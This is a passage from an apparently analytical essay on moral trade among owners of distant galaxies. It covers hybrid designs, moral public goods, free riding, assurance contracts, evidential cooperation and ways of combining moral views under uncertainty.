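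If the two goods share nothing, that fraction is 0.5, so putting both in one mind saves no resources compared with dividing the galaxies. If they share half of the mind, the fraction is 0.67, and if they share nine-tenths, it is 0.91.

### Equal partners

Consider *n* value systems whose holders own equal shares, value resources linearly, and see no value in what the others would build. If they split the galaxies, each gets 1/*n* of its maximum. A hybrid that gives each of them the same fraction *h* of its maximum is therefore better for everyone when

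*h* > 1/*n*.

The hybrid multiplies what each gets by *n* × *h*. Since *h* can't exceed 1, two partners can at most double their value.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates this with two galaxy owners, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. Even if both got 99.999 per cent of the value they could possibly get from the two galaxies, each would only about double what they could get from one. A hundredfold gain would require a design that was nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once, and Forethought doesn't expect one to exist in most cases. Similarly, in the model of shared minds, if nine-tenths of each mind serves every purpose, 100 partners gain about ninefold and no number of partners can gain more than tenfold.

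A hybrid can be useful even if it favours one side. Suppose a design gives the bliss group 0.9 of its maximum and the wisdom group only 0.4. Using it everywhere would leave the wisdom group worse off than an equal split would. But if the partners use it in 70 per cent of the galaxies and fill the rest with purely wise beings, the bliss group gets 0.63 and the wisdom group 0.58. Some such mixture benefits everyone whenever the hybrid's scores add up to more than 1, however many partners there are and whatever shares they own.

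The threshold changes if the partners care about what the others would build by default. If each partner assigns those uses a value-efficiency of *v*, splitting gives each of them

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *v*.

With two partners and *v* at 0.2, a hybrid has to give each more than 0.6, and it can raise their value by at most two-thirds. If *v* is negative, a much worse hybrid is good enough. In Ord's gun control case, for example, the two colleagues' donations would cancel out, so *v* is −1 and the threshold is zero. They should therefore prefer any charity that both think does some good. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, *v* is −0.5 and the threshold is 0.25. This matches Ord's calculation that they should switch to Oxfam if money does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

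### A partner with a small share

The twofold limit applies only to equal partners. A group with a share *s* of the resources would get only a fraction *s* of its maximum value by splitting them, so a perfect hybrid would multiply its value by 1/*s*, or by 100 for a group with 1 per cent.

Forethought suggests that a minority who care about the welfare of digital beings could bargain with a majority who care little about it, as long as the majority would give up little by improving that welfare. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the minority could get. The majority owns 1 − *s* of the resources and wants digital beings for its own purposes. Let *x* measure how far the design of those beings moves from the majority's ideal (*x* = 0) towards the minority's (*x* = 1). The majority loses a fraction *x*² of its maximum value, and the minority gains a fraction *x* of its own.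 The trade-off curve bulges outwards, like the one Tomasik drew for the ecologists and the animal welfarists.

Without a deal, the majority gets 1 − *s* of its maximum from its own galaxies. It should therefore accept any design for all the galaxies that keeps at least that much:

1 − *x*² ≥ 1 − *s*, which means *x* ≤ √*s*.

| Minority's share (*s*) | Most it can get from a shared design | Multiple of its share |
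|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001 | 1,000 |

For a 1 per cent minority, the best shared design is worth as much as exchanging each of its galaxies for ten others. But these figures are upper limits, because at *x* = √*s* the majority gains nothing and has no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution puts *x* at about 0.061 when *s* is 1 per cent. The minority then gets about six times its share, and the majority gets 0.996 of its maximum instead of the 0.99 it would get without a deal.

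### When the minority is fussy

This result depends on the minority getting a tenth of its maximum value from a design that has moved a tenth of the way towards its ideal. On a fussy view, it would get far less. Suppose the minority's value is the product of five factors, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, and the shared design gives each factor a value of 0.1. The minority then gets 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. It would get 0.01, a thousand times as much, by keeping its own galaxies and using them as well as possible, so it should refuse the deal.

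The table shows what happens between these two cases, with the minority's value equal to *x*^*k* and its share still at 1 per cent.

| Exponent (*k*) | Minority's value at *x* = 0.1 | Compared with keeping its own 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.032 | 3 times as much |
| 2 | 0.01 | the same |
| 3 | 0.001 | a tenth |
| 5 | 0.00001 | a thousandth |

The threshold is *k* = 2, whatever the minority's share. Above it, no design on this curve can benefit both sides. For example, when *k* is 5, the two scores are *x*⁵ and 1 − *x*², which add up to less than 1 for every *x* between 0 and 1.

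However, the majority may already want some of what the minority needs. If the majority's ideal scores 0.9 on four of the five factors, the shared design has to improve only the fifth. Raising that factor from 0 to 0.1 gives the minority 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, which is more than six times its share. A fussy minority should therefore work out what the majority would provide anyway before turning down a shared design.

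### Are small changes cheap?

The loss should generally grow like *x*². If value varies smoothly with design, it is nearly flat around the best design, like the ground at the top of a smooth hill. A small departure from that design therefore loses very little value, and halving the departure cuts the loss to about a quarter. The other side's best design is different, so it can gain in direct proportion to the change.

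The best reason to hope for hybrids even between linear views is that each side may be able to add something the other values while losing little of what it values itself. Forethought suggests that a hedonist could add freedom to her society with little loss of pleasure, and a freedom lover could add pleasure with little loss of freedom. If each controls half the galaxies, gives up 1 per cent of the value of their own half, and gets a tenth of the maximum from the other's half, the value each receives rises from 0.5 to 0.545 of the maximum. MacAskill notes in a footnote that the correct view gains more from trade when the concessions one side prizes require little sacrifice from the other.

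But a peak can be smooth at the top and still be very narrow. Let *w* be the width of the majority's peak, so that a change of *x* reduces the majority's value by (*x*/*w*)². The majority will then accept a change of at most *w* × √*s*, which exceeds the minority's share, *s*, only if *w* is greater than √*s*. For a 1 per cent minority, *w* has to be above 0.1. If *w* is 0.01, the majority will accept a change of only 0.001, and the minority would do ten times better on its own.

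Value can drop sharply with even a small move away from a peak. For example, the members of a religious majority might think that altering one word of a ritual makes it worthless.

### Between linear views and between easygoing ones

Forethought doubts that the same resources can go far towards satisfying two linear views at once, because each view has its own very specific best design. The argument is stronger if the distribution of value has a fat tail, because very few designs then come close to the best one.

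To see how much the tail matters, suppose engineers can choose from a trillion designs, and each design's scores on the two views are independent. If the scores on each view follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 50,000 designs achieve at least half of the best score on both views. If instead the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*, which is a fat tail, only about two designs reach half of the best score on either view alone. The chance that any design does so on both views is about four in a trillion.

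But the scores may well be related. Ord plots the options in a moral trade as points on a graph, with one party's score on each axis. The points tend to lie along a rising diagonal if the two moral views are aligned and a falling one if they are opposed. Bliss and wisdom could be aligned among ordinary designs, since both need a mind. They could be opposed among the most efficient designs, since computing power used for reflection can't also produce bliss.

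The calculation also treats the designs as unrelated, whereas the argument from small changes assumes that very similar designs are almost equally good. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate for highly optimised minds, and this is the main uncertainty about how much hybrids could recover on a linear view.

Hybrids between easygoing views should be common, because a shared design has to provide only a moderate amount of what each side wants. Under the intermediate ceiling used earlier, a design that gives a 1 per cent minority a tenth of the linear maximum raises the minority's score from 0.10 to 0.55, the same increase as a one-for-ten exchange of galaxies would produce.

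Equal partners with such views have much less to gain. Each already scores 0.92 by taking half of the galaxies, so even a perfect hybrid would add only about 9 per cent. When both groups have easygoing views, a hybrid mainly helps a group whose share is too small to bring it close to its maximum score.

### Why similar views can gain less

People with different values can sometimes share resources more easily than people with similar values. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Claudia might both be happy with a wild valley that has a temple in it. If each got 90 per cent of the value she would get from using the whole valley her own way, they would do 80 per cent better than by splitting the land evenly. Annie and Bob can only split it, because both think that nobody can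 worship the two gods at once. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences" effect. The example depends on each god requiring exclusive worship, and many real people worship several gods.

A model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* applies the same idea to distant galaxies. It calls people *bodhisattvas* if they are highly motivated to pursue the correct values, and *rivals* if their preferences are also linear but incompatible with those of bodhisattvas. Rivals might want to leave space untouched, or to fill it with human-like minds or a different kind of flourishing. Like bodhisattvas, they care about remote places and have uses for vast resources, which is partly why the two groups compete.

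In this model, everyone else is satisfied with nearby galaxies. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal resources, the bodhisattvas achieve *B*/(*B* + *R*) of the total possible value, or half if the groups are the same size. A hybrid that gave both groups 0.8 of the possible value would raise the bodhisattvas' fraction to 0.8. A shared design would therefore be most useful between these two groups, although they may also have the most trouble finding one.

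People with similar views can also gain little from sharing resources because each already values the other's use highly. If Annie thought that Bob's congregations were 80 per cent as good as her own, splitting the land would already give her 0.9. Small gains from sharing may therefore mean either that the other side's use is nearly as good as one's own or that it is worthless and no hybrid exists. An evaluator must estimate *v* first to tell these cases apart.

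### Why agreement today is a poor guide

Almost everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought points out that these goods are means to many different ends, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what is good in itself. We can therefore overestimate a hybrid if we check it against the goods that people want now, because a healthy, rich and free society would look like a hybrid of nearly all value systems.

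In the model of shared minds, *f* is high today because people need to be fed, safe and well before they can be blissful or wise. But designers who want only bliss will look for ways to remove every part of a mind that doesn't contribute to it. As they succeed, *f* falls, and so does the advantage of putting both goods in the same mind.

Forethought suggests that a life designed for maximum pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with few meaningful preferences left. People who think wellbeing consists in satisfied preferences might believe a life gets worse as it approaches this state, while hedonists believe it gets better.

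Forethought compares moral reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. People who have each walked ten metres must still be close together, but we can infer little from this about how close they will be after 100 miles. Two people whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

People who accept the same moral theory can still disagree greatly about which uses of resources are valuable. Two classical utilitarians might disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, or what size and type of brain produces them most efficiently. On a linear view with a fat tail, each might find what the other does with their galaxies nearly worthless, although today they would support the same charities.

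Several other mistakes make a hybrid look better than it is:

- **Taking conformity for agreement.** People often adopt the views of those around them to avoid conflict. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which turned against polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so conformity can change what people really believe. But owners of distant galaxies will face much less pressure from their neighbours, and any agreement that depends on it may not last.
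- **Agreeing only about what to avoid.** A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for a "worthy successor" that is radically different from us. Both want to prevent obvious AI catastrophes, but they may disagree profoundly about what should happen afterwards. A plan that only prevents catastrophe may look equally good to both because it leaves that question open.
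- **Using the wrong maximum.** Both sides should compare a hybrid with the best that they could do with the same resources, not with life today. A society of healthy scholars who love their work might seem 90 per cent ideal to hedonists and lovers of wisdom alike. If a galaxy designed purely for bliss would contain a thousand times as much pleasure, the hedonists would get only 0.001 of their maximum from the scholars. They would do ten times better by keeping a 1 per cent share of the galaxies for themselves.

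## Goods that many value systems each value a little

There may be something that a billion people would each be slightly glad to see, even though there is probably no design that almost fully satisfies a hundred value systems. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming or distant poverty. An *idiosyncratic good*, such as perhaps copies of oneself, matters only to the person or group that funds it.

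Economists call a good public if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount left for others and nobody can stop others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob, who pays for a streetlight and can't stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Lighthouse owners may have solved this problem by collecting harbour fees, but nobody can charge people who benefit only by being glad that a happy civilisation exists.

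### From poor relief to galaxies

Milton Friedman described the problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). The sight of poverty distressed him, so he benefited equally whether he or someone else paid to relieve it. People might therefore be willing to contribute only if they were assured that everyone else would. Friedman thought public pressure could provide that assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

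*Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (Hochman and Rodgers, 1969) turned this into a formal model. Suppose Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, a transfer can make both better off. Economists had mostly treated redistribution as a question of fairness, as if the people who paid for it got nothing in return. Two people might arrange the transfer themselves, but in a large population each Mutt can hope that the others will pay, so the Mutts may all choose a tax that forces each of them to contribute.

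In one example, five people earn from $1,000 to $5,000, and each wants to give every poorer person 5 per cent of the gap between their incomes. The richest pays $500, the poorest receives $500, and marginal tax rates rise to 20 per cent. This justifies a progressive tax without anyone having to compare different people's welfare. But the model assumes that political institutions prevent *free riding*, enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it.

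Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagined a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares about all the peasants together as much as about himself. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving away a dollar is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive a thousand times as much, which is worth ten times as much to him as the dollar he loses. Each noble would therefore refuse to give on his own, but would vote for such taxes until the nobles' total income was about the same as the peasants'.

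Christiano was answering David Friedman, Milton's son, who had argued that some kind soul would feed the hungry without help from the state.

### A million owners

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies the idea to space with a hypothetical in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each values a galaxy filled with copies of themselves a thousand times as much as one filled with a shared good, such as happy, flourishing civilisations. They don't care about anyone else's copies, and they value everything linearly.

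Let a galaxy of one's own copies be worth 1, so that a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001. Owners who act alone make copies, and each gets 1. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,

a thousandfold gain by their own values.

More generally, suppose *N* owners have equal resources and each values the idiosyncratic good *k* times as much as the shared one. Cooperation multiplies what each gets by *N*/*k*, so it benefits them when

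*N* > *k*.

With *k* at 1,000, ten cooperating owners would each get a hundredth of what they could have had alone. The condition is the same as for hybrid goods, with *h* equal to 1/*k*. A shared good can therefore score very low on every value system and still be worth funding, provided its score doesn't fall as more partners join.

Large owners gain less. Someone with 10,000 of the million galaxies could fill them with copies worth 10,000, so they would lose by trading them for something worth 1,000. Even if everyone else's contribution depended on theirs, they should contribute at most about 991 galaxies.

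### One ruler or ten billion owners

Forethought's second example adds ordinary needs. There is $100 trillion to spend, and each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is the person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is their spending on copies of themselves, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| Who decides | Value to a spender of one more dollar for the shared good | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
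|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | 5 × 10⁻¹² | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners, uncoordinated | 5 × 10⁻¹² | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners, coordinated | 0.05 | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The marginal values Forethought gives explain each row. Another dollar on copies is always worth 0.025. Another dollar on basics is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches $400, so the ruler and the uncoordinated owners each spend $400 on basics and the rest on copies. When ten billion people coordinate, each dollar one person contributes brings ten billion dollars to the shared good. This is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar on copies. Each person therefore spends on basics only until another dollar on them is worth 0.05, which happens at $100.

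Spending on the shared good rises abruptly as more owners coordinate. If people value copies five billion times as much as the shared good, four billion coordinated owners would spend nothing on it, but ten billion would spend 99 per cent of their wealth on it. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If the ratio is a few thousand, a modest number of cooperating owners is enough for them to fund the shared good.

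Although coordination redirects nearly all the money, each person's utility rises only from 260 to 505. Someone who kept their own $10,000 while everyone else contributed would get about 755. In the million-owner example, a contributor gets 1,000 and a free rider gets 1,000.999. The gain from free riding there is a tiny fraction of what is at stake, but it is still a reason not to contribute.

### When wants have other shapes

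Both examples assume that people always want more copies and more of the shared good. Forethought tried several other utility functions, with mixed results.

When people learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought, they seldom give a much larger share of their income, as if they had a fixed budget for altruism. An owner with such a budget who devotes 3 per cent of their resources to shared goods will still devote 3 per cent if coordination lets the same resources produce a billion times as much of those goods. That 3 per cent will achieve much more if the group chooses well, but the owner will not move any resources from copies to shared goods. This pattern could arise if a person is like two agents, one selfish and one altruistic, bargaining over a single budget. If only the selfish agent's wants have diminishing returns, though, the altruistic share of the budget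 grows with wealth.

Diminishing returns can also make a single ruler more generous than many separate owners. Let each person's utility be √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* now covers all private spending. A single ruler would spend about 1 per cent of all resources on the shared good. A hundred uncoordinated owners would spend about 0.01 per cent, because a hundred people's private wants absorb much more than one person's. If the hundred owners coordinated, they would spend half of all resources on the shared good.

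If people's private wants can be fully satisfied, spreading power can reduce funding for a shared good even when people coordinate. Suppose 1,000 people share 10,000 units of resources. Each wants only one unit for themselves, and values it too highly to give it up even when they coordinate. Together they would spend 9,000 units on the shared good, whereas a single ruler with the same wants would spend 9,999.

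In every case Forethought checked, coordination increased spending on shared goods or left it unchanged. The argument for distributing power widely is weaker because it depends on people being able to coordinate, and even then it can fail if their private wants are fully satisfied.

### Getting people to pay

Governments fund most public goods today by taxing everyone, including people who don't want what the taxes buy. Suppose four billion of the ten billion owners don't value the shared good. The other six billion could still gain by pooling their own money, since a dollar from each would be worth 0.03 to each of them. But if they outvote the rest and tax everyone until each has $100 left, their utility rises to 505 while the minority's falls from 260 to 10.

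Voters may also fail to fund what the theory recommends. In Hochman and Rodgers's model, the poorest people gain most from redistribution. But in the estimate they compared it with, of how taxes and public spending affected American families in 1960, families with incomes under $2,000 gained about $441 on net, while those with $2,000 to $2,999 gained about $1,110.

Forethought still thinks taxation is the best method available. It favours spreading power widely under one government, or a few, that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. Millions of independent states would face the same free-rider problem as millions of individuals. Since galaxies are so far apart, such a government might have to settle the tax before the first probes leave.

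Social norms can lead people to contribute because they want praise, fear blame or want to live up to their self-image. Forethought expects these norms to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands. Communities of that size could be enough when copies are worth a thousand times as much as the shared good, but not when they are worth five billion times as much. Norms can also form around arbitrary goals, and if they demand too much or punish too harshly, nobody can renegotiate them.

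Voluntary contracts would avoid taxing the unwilling. An *assurance contract* binds its signatories only if enough people sign. If everyone has to sign, one refusal voids the contract, whether from spite, confusion or a mistake about one's own values. If only 90 per cent have to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10 per cent who don't contribute.

Forethought modelled a contract of the second kind for 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own copies. If 900 sign, each signatory pays $1 and gets $9 worth of value. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1 per cent as much as their own copies, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If those 100 million people value the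 good only 0.001 per cent as much, the contract succeeds just 0.001 per cent of the time, although success would give each signatory $900 worth of value for $1.

Other designs have similar problems. *Dominant assurance contracts* pay signatories a little if the deal fails, but this doesn't stop people from holding out in the hope that it will succeed without them. *Quadratic funding* attracts donors by matching their gifts, but somebody has to supply the matching money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, within some classes of one-shot mechanism, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes.

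Smaller contracts might do better when there are many more people than the minimum. The million owners could divide into 500 groups of 2,000, each with a contract that all its members must sign. A member whose signature completed the deal would give up 1 and gain 2. If one person in 10,000 refuses at random, a single contract for all million owners is practically certain to fail, but about 82 per cent of the small contracts would succeed. This works only if the organisers don't replace people who refuse, because otherwise people could free-ride by refusing. Smaller contracts don't help when ten billion people need at least five billion partners.

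Advanced technology may create a new way to free-ride. Someone who expects a contract to fund a shared good could alter their own mind to stop caring about that good. The organisers would then fund it without them. The organisers could commit in advance to include everyone who ever cared, but potential contributors could try to alter themselves before the organisers commit. Forethought suspects this problem may have no solution.

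### Cooperation without contact

Under *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, agents who can never meet act on values they share, because each one's choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If your opponent thinks almost exactly as you do, whatever reasoning leads you to cooperate will probably lead them to cooperate too, so you have a reason to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality*.

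If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason much as we do. Oesterheld argues that they would gain most if they all maximised the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions, and that we can get at least weak evidence about what distant agents want.

Moral public goods suit this kind of cooperation well. An owner who spends a dollar on copies of themselves learns that similar agents elsewhere probably do the same, and those agents' copies are worthless to the owner. If the owner spends the dollar on something they all value, the matching dollars count too. Forethought's multiplier is

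(correlated agents who value the shared good) / (correlated agents who value the same idiosyncratic good),

with each agent weighted by how strongly their choice correlates with the owner's. Cooperation pays if the multiplier is greater than *k*.

For example, suppose a trillion correlated agents value the shared good, and a million of them would also value this owner's copies. If all the correlations are equally strong, the multiplier is a million. If the million are perfectly correlated with the owner and the rest are only 1 per cent correlated, the multiplier is about 10,000, which is still enough if *k* is 1,000. At 0.01 per cent, it is about 100, which is too small, so the owner should make copies instead. Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰, but its authors disagree about the size because they disagree about how closely a person's way of making decisions is tied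 to their idiosyncratic values.

This removes the incentive to free-ride, because an owner who defects gets evidence that the others defect too. It also works for a single ruler, who has no one on Earth to cooperate with but may have countless counterparts elsewhere.

The main objection is that the owner's choice doesn't affect what distant agents do, so causal decision theory recommends making copies. Defenders reply that two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma who reason this way both defect, and both do worse than two who trust the correlation. That reply is persuasive for identical players, but the case for giving up a galaxy also requires that agents with different values, histories and ways of thinking be correlated with us in this particular decision, and strongly enough compared with agents who share our idiosyncratic values. Nobody knows how to measure that. Some of the research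 took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but according to the center's *Overview* it is not a current priority there.

An evaluator estimating *v* should therefore allow for the chance that many owners will never cooperate in this way. If the owners of a tenth of the others' resources cooperated, and the shared good had a value-efficiency of 0.5, they would contribute 0.05 to *v*.

### Is the shared good any good?

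Coordination that produces a thousandfold gain by the owners' own values may produce no gain by the correct ones. Forethought gives two examples. People might agree to leave huge regions of space as nature preserves, which it considers worthless, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which is worse than nothing. Forethought considers personal consumption weakly good, so in either case the outcome would have been better if people had failed to coordinate and spent their resources on themselves.

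Suppose holders of the correct values own 1 per cent of resources and keep using them as well as possible. The others achieve 0.003 when they act alone, as in the estimate based on American households, so the total is 0.013 on a linear view. The next table shows what happens if the others put all their resources into one shared good. The scores are illustrative, apart from the zero for nature preserves.

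| Shared good | Its value-efficiency | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best lives | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Happy societies of a familiar kind | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Nature preserves | 0 | 0.01 |
| Excessive punishment | −0.1 | −0.09 |

Forethought doubts that bad shared goods will dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. This is a good reason to expect few projects like the one in the last row, but a weaker reason to expect few like the one in the third, since hardly anyone objects to an empty galaxy. Coordination could also make it easier to threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike. Forethought thinks the group would still be better off by its own values, but people who care most about preventing harm would bear the risk and get less of the benefit.

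People may also prefer to cooperate on a less widely shared good. Forethought imagines a nationalist in a world of ten billion people, a billion of whom are nationalists for the same country. Per unit of resources, he values copies of himself at 1, his nation's benefit at 0.01 and the global shared good at 0.0001. He should cooperate with his fellow nationalists rather than with everyone, because each unit he contributes then brings him a billion times 0.01, or 10 million, instead of ten billion times 0.0001, or 1 million.

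The same arithmetic can lead people to pass over the best use of resources. Suppose all million owners value happy human societies at 0.001, while one in a hundred also values the best use at 0.01. Those 10,000 people would each get a value of 100 by funding the best use together, but 1,000 by joining everyone else to fund human societies. They would do better in the larger coalition even though they think the best use is ten times as good.

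If moral realism is true, many people might give a little weight to whatever is in fact best. With a million owners, it would be worth funding if each gave it more than a millionth of the weight they give their own copies, unless a more popular good competed with it. But the owners would also have to agree on what is best, and Forethought notes that today's agreement about health and wealth is little evidence that they would. Evidential cooperation might favour goods that appeal to very different kinds of mind, and Forethought thinks such goods are more likely to be the right ones. It might equally favour survival, growth and knowledge, because civilisations that want these are the ones that last long enough to cooperate.

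On a fussy view, even a harmless and universally popular good can have a *v* near zero. Humans might especially value minds like their own, and so fill space with happy human societies, even though other kinds of mind could have more joy, freedom or fulfilment per unit of resources. If those minds could have a thousand times as much, the human societies would have a *v* of 0.001, and ninety-nine galaxies of them would add about a tenth as much value as one well-used galaxy.

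In that situation, making the owners more altruistic would achieve nothing, because they already spend everything they have on the shared good. Persuading them to fund a shared good that scores 0.1 instead would raise the value of the whole from 0.011 to 0.109.

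## Combining the answers when unsure which view is correct

Filling every galaxy with happy human societies might achieve a thousandth of the possible value on a fussy linear view, but nearly all of it on a bounded view with a low ceiling. An evaluator who finds both views credible needs a way to combine these scores into one to decide which deals to seek.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem using three utilitarian views: a *linear* one, a *bounded* one with a ceiling and a floor, and a *harm-averse* one with the same ceiling but no floor.

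| Future | Linear | Bounded | Harm-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Someone who gives each view a third of their credence might average the scores. A common-sense utopia then scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53, so a 54 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is slightly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. On the linear view alone, a 0.02 per cent chance would be enough, while on either of the other views the chance would have to exceed 80 per cent.

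The average depends on the credences, and it falls to 0.40 with half of the credence on the linear view. It also depends on a choice that is much easier to miss.

### A hidden exchange rate

The scale built from gambles only lets us compare differences in value within a single view. If we multiplied every score in the harm-averse column by a thousand, that view would still rank every gamble in the same order. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 is therefore harmless within one view. But when we average across views, we assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice entirely arbitrary.

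Total and average utilitarianism show how much the choice of how to compare stakes across views can matter. The total view favours halving everyone's wellbeing if that quadruples the population, and the average view opposes it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that if we treat the two as agreeing about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view will decide almost every real question, because its stakes scale with a population of billions. The average view will decide almost every question if we instead treat them as agreeing about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

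### Two options, six verdicts

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the methods using a choice between two options. The safety-focused option has a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The expected scores below assume that dystopia means the worst feasible future.

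| Option | Linear | Bounded | Harm-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 |

The next table combines these scores, giving each view equal credence. Each row sets a different quantity equal across the views before combining the scores, then rescales the results so that the best feasible future scores 1.

| Quantity set equal on every view | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
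|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation, worst future very rare | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Standard deviation, worst future less rare | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

When the views are scaled so that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same on each, the upside-focused option falls short of the best future by hundreds of times as much as extinction does. This result comes entirely from the harm-averse column, where a 10 per cent chance of the worst future lowers the option's value by 1,000.

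**Worst to best.** This method divides the harm-averse scores by 10,001 and the others by 2, so the loss of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.1 and the upside-focused option wins. It gives every view the same total range but ignores how the scores are spread within that range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a version of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Because the absolutist view sorts nearly all acts into permitted and forbidden, a single lie spans its full range and so counts as heavily as condemning ten billion people to agony. Under this method, Sophie should tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were only a millionth of a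 per cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also object to every method that uses the best or worst feasible future as an anchor. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the linear view, that made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If we fix that future's score at 1, the score for saving one planet falls to less than a billionth of what it was on the linear view, but hardly changes on the bounded view. The linear view would therefore lose nearly all its influence over a decision about that planet merely because the universe turned out to be larger than expected, which they reasonably find absurd.

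**Variance normalisation** divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, so that the spread of scores is equal on every view. The standard deviation depends on how likely each outcome is, so the method needs a prior probability distribution over outcomes. In both rows above, the prior gives the best future a 1 per cent chance and common-sense utopia a 49 per cent chance. The worst future has a 0.01 per cent chance in one row and a 1 per cent chance in the other, and extinction makes up the rest. In the row with the 0.01 per cent chance, the standard deviations are about 0.1 on the linear view, 0.4 on the bounded view and 100 on the harm-averse view.

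Making the worst future a hundred times more likely reverses the ranking, because it spreads out the harm-averse view's scores and so reduces that view's influence. The two options tie when the chance of the worst future is about 0.04 per cent. They are also nearly equal under Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead, but I would not read much into so narrow a margin.

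The case for variance normalisation is that it gives equally credible views equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat each view as a point whose coordinates are the scores it assigns to the options. A view that scores every option the same has no influence on a decision, so they measure a view's influence by its distance from the nearest such view. If distance is measured in a straight line, views have equal influence when their scores have equal variance. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other methods, including one that equalises the gap between each view's lowest and highest scores, so this argument alone doesn't show that variance is the right thing to equalise. They prefer variance partly because a separate argument about voting power also supports it.

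One objection is that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. If a view implies that a decision matters little, we should presumably represent that view as having little at stake. The paper's authors disagree about whether giving views equal say is relevant to how they really compare.

Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) raises a different problem, first for people who follow whichever theory they find most credible. Suppose someone is evenly split between two theories and is about to read an argument that will shift them to 60–40 one way or the other. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on its rival, and an option worth 4 on both. If they follow the favoured theory, they will always take the first option. But if either theory is true, there is only a 60 per cent chance that the argument will favour it. On both theories,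 this plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 they would get by always taking the second option.

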